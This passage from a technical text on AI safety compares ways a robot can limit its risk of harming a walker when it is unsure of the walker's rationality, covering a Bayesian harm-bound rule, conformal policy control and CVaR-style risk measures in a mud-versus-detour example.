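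Of the hundred walkers in the last section who made the same choices, 95 had β = 1 and 5 had β = 0.5. A robot that assumes β = 1 for everyone puts the probability that the mud is worse than a 3.8-step detour at about 0.02%, so with α = 1% it sends them all through the mud. The mud is the wrong choice for about 3.3% of them. A robot that knew the mix of β values would calculate 3.3% and decline to send them through the mud.

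Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a more cautious q. Because false theories can outweigh the true one in an average, they use a single theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, the one with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. They prove that, with enough independent observations, this theory's predicted probability of harm is at least as large as the true probability. If we treat each β as a theory, the products for the 3.8-step detour are 0.95 × 0.0002 and 0.05 × 0.66, so the rule selects β = 0.5, which gives a 66% chance of harm, and rejects the mud.

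The proof requires that the true theory have nonzero prior probability and that no two theories predict the same observations. The second condition fails on the muddy path, since both values of β can explain the choices at d = 2 equally well. With a 3.3-step detour, the theory with β = 1 gives harm a probability of 9% and has the larger product, so the rule gives 9%, although the probability of harm is 94% if β is 0.5.

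### Guarantees without a model of the person

Conformal methods estimate the risk of harm from recorded harm instead of from a posterior. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a safe policy that has already been used and a log of its actions, including which ones violated a constraint. To estimate how often a new policy would cause violations, they reweight each logged case by how much more likely the new policy is than the safe one to take that action. They cap this ratio, starting with a cap that keeps the new policy close to the safe one and raising it only while the estimated risk, with a margin for finite data, stays below the target risk level α. They prove that the expected loss in the next case is then at most α, without assuming that the model is correct.

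Suppose a safe policy sends the walker through the mud on 50 of 1,000 mornings, and the walker complains about 40 of those and never about the detour. A policy that chooses the mud on a fraction m of mornings would draw complaints on about 0.8m of all mornings. If complaints are limited to α = 10% of mornings, the robot may choose the mud on at most about 12% of them. The same limit applies even if the robot's wrong β makes it certain that mud is always best. If the safe policy had never chosen the mud, the new one could not choose it either, because its probability of doing so must be a finite multiple of the safe policy's.

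Prinster and colleagues ran experiments on tasks including medical question answering and designing biological molecules. In the molecular task, a moderate limit on risk sometimes led to better designs, because the system wasted fewer trials on molecules that could not be made.

Like the guarantee for conformal intervals, this one uses the logged frequency of harm to limit the risk in the next case, so it holds only if that case comes from the same source as the logged ones. A new walker, a shorter detour or a change in how the walker responds breaks that condition. Prinster and colleagues can correct for the change in the robot's own behaviour because they know both policies' probabilities, but they assume the environment stays the same. The guarantee is also an average, so it allows frequent harm on a rare type of morning.

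The loss must also be something that someone observes, such as a complaint. Walker B, who perceives every detour as half its length, would complain about the mud on some mornings when it was the better choice.

### Two kinds of missing knowledge

Every rule in the table below uses only the posterior. The choice for the walker with w = 4 is between the mud and the 3.8-step detour, so the detour is right. The variance penalty uses τ = 1.

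| Rule | Robot that assumes β = 1 | Robot that infers β |
|---|---|---|
| Average return of the mud | −3.0, takes the mud | −3.7, takes the mud |
| CVaR at 0.95 | −3.5, takes the mud | −6.4, takes the detour |
| Average minus variance penalty | −3.0, takes the mud | −4.2, takes the detour |
| Act if the probability of harm is below 5% | 0.02%, takes the mud | 37%, takes the detour |

The second robot is cautious because the choices at d = 2 leave one direction of the reward undetermined, and the lava case works the same way. In both cases the prior determines how cautious the robot is, but the robot still represents its uncertainty. The first robot has ruled out the possibility that matters, so more risk aversion mostly makes it wary of small variations around w = 3. To reject the mud under CVaR, it would have to average over roughly the worst 1 in 2,000 cases.

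Giving the true error a little probability works much better. If the robot puts 95% on β = 1 and 5% on β = 0.5, the mud's CVaR at 0.95 falls to about −4.0 and the robot takes the detour. The 5% has to go to the right alternative, though. If it went to β = 2, which implies that w is about 2.5, the CVaR would stay near −3.5 and the robot would still choose the mud.
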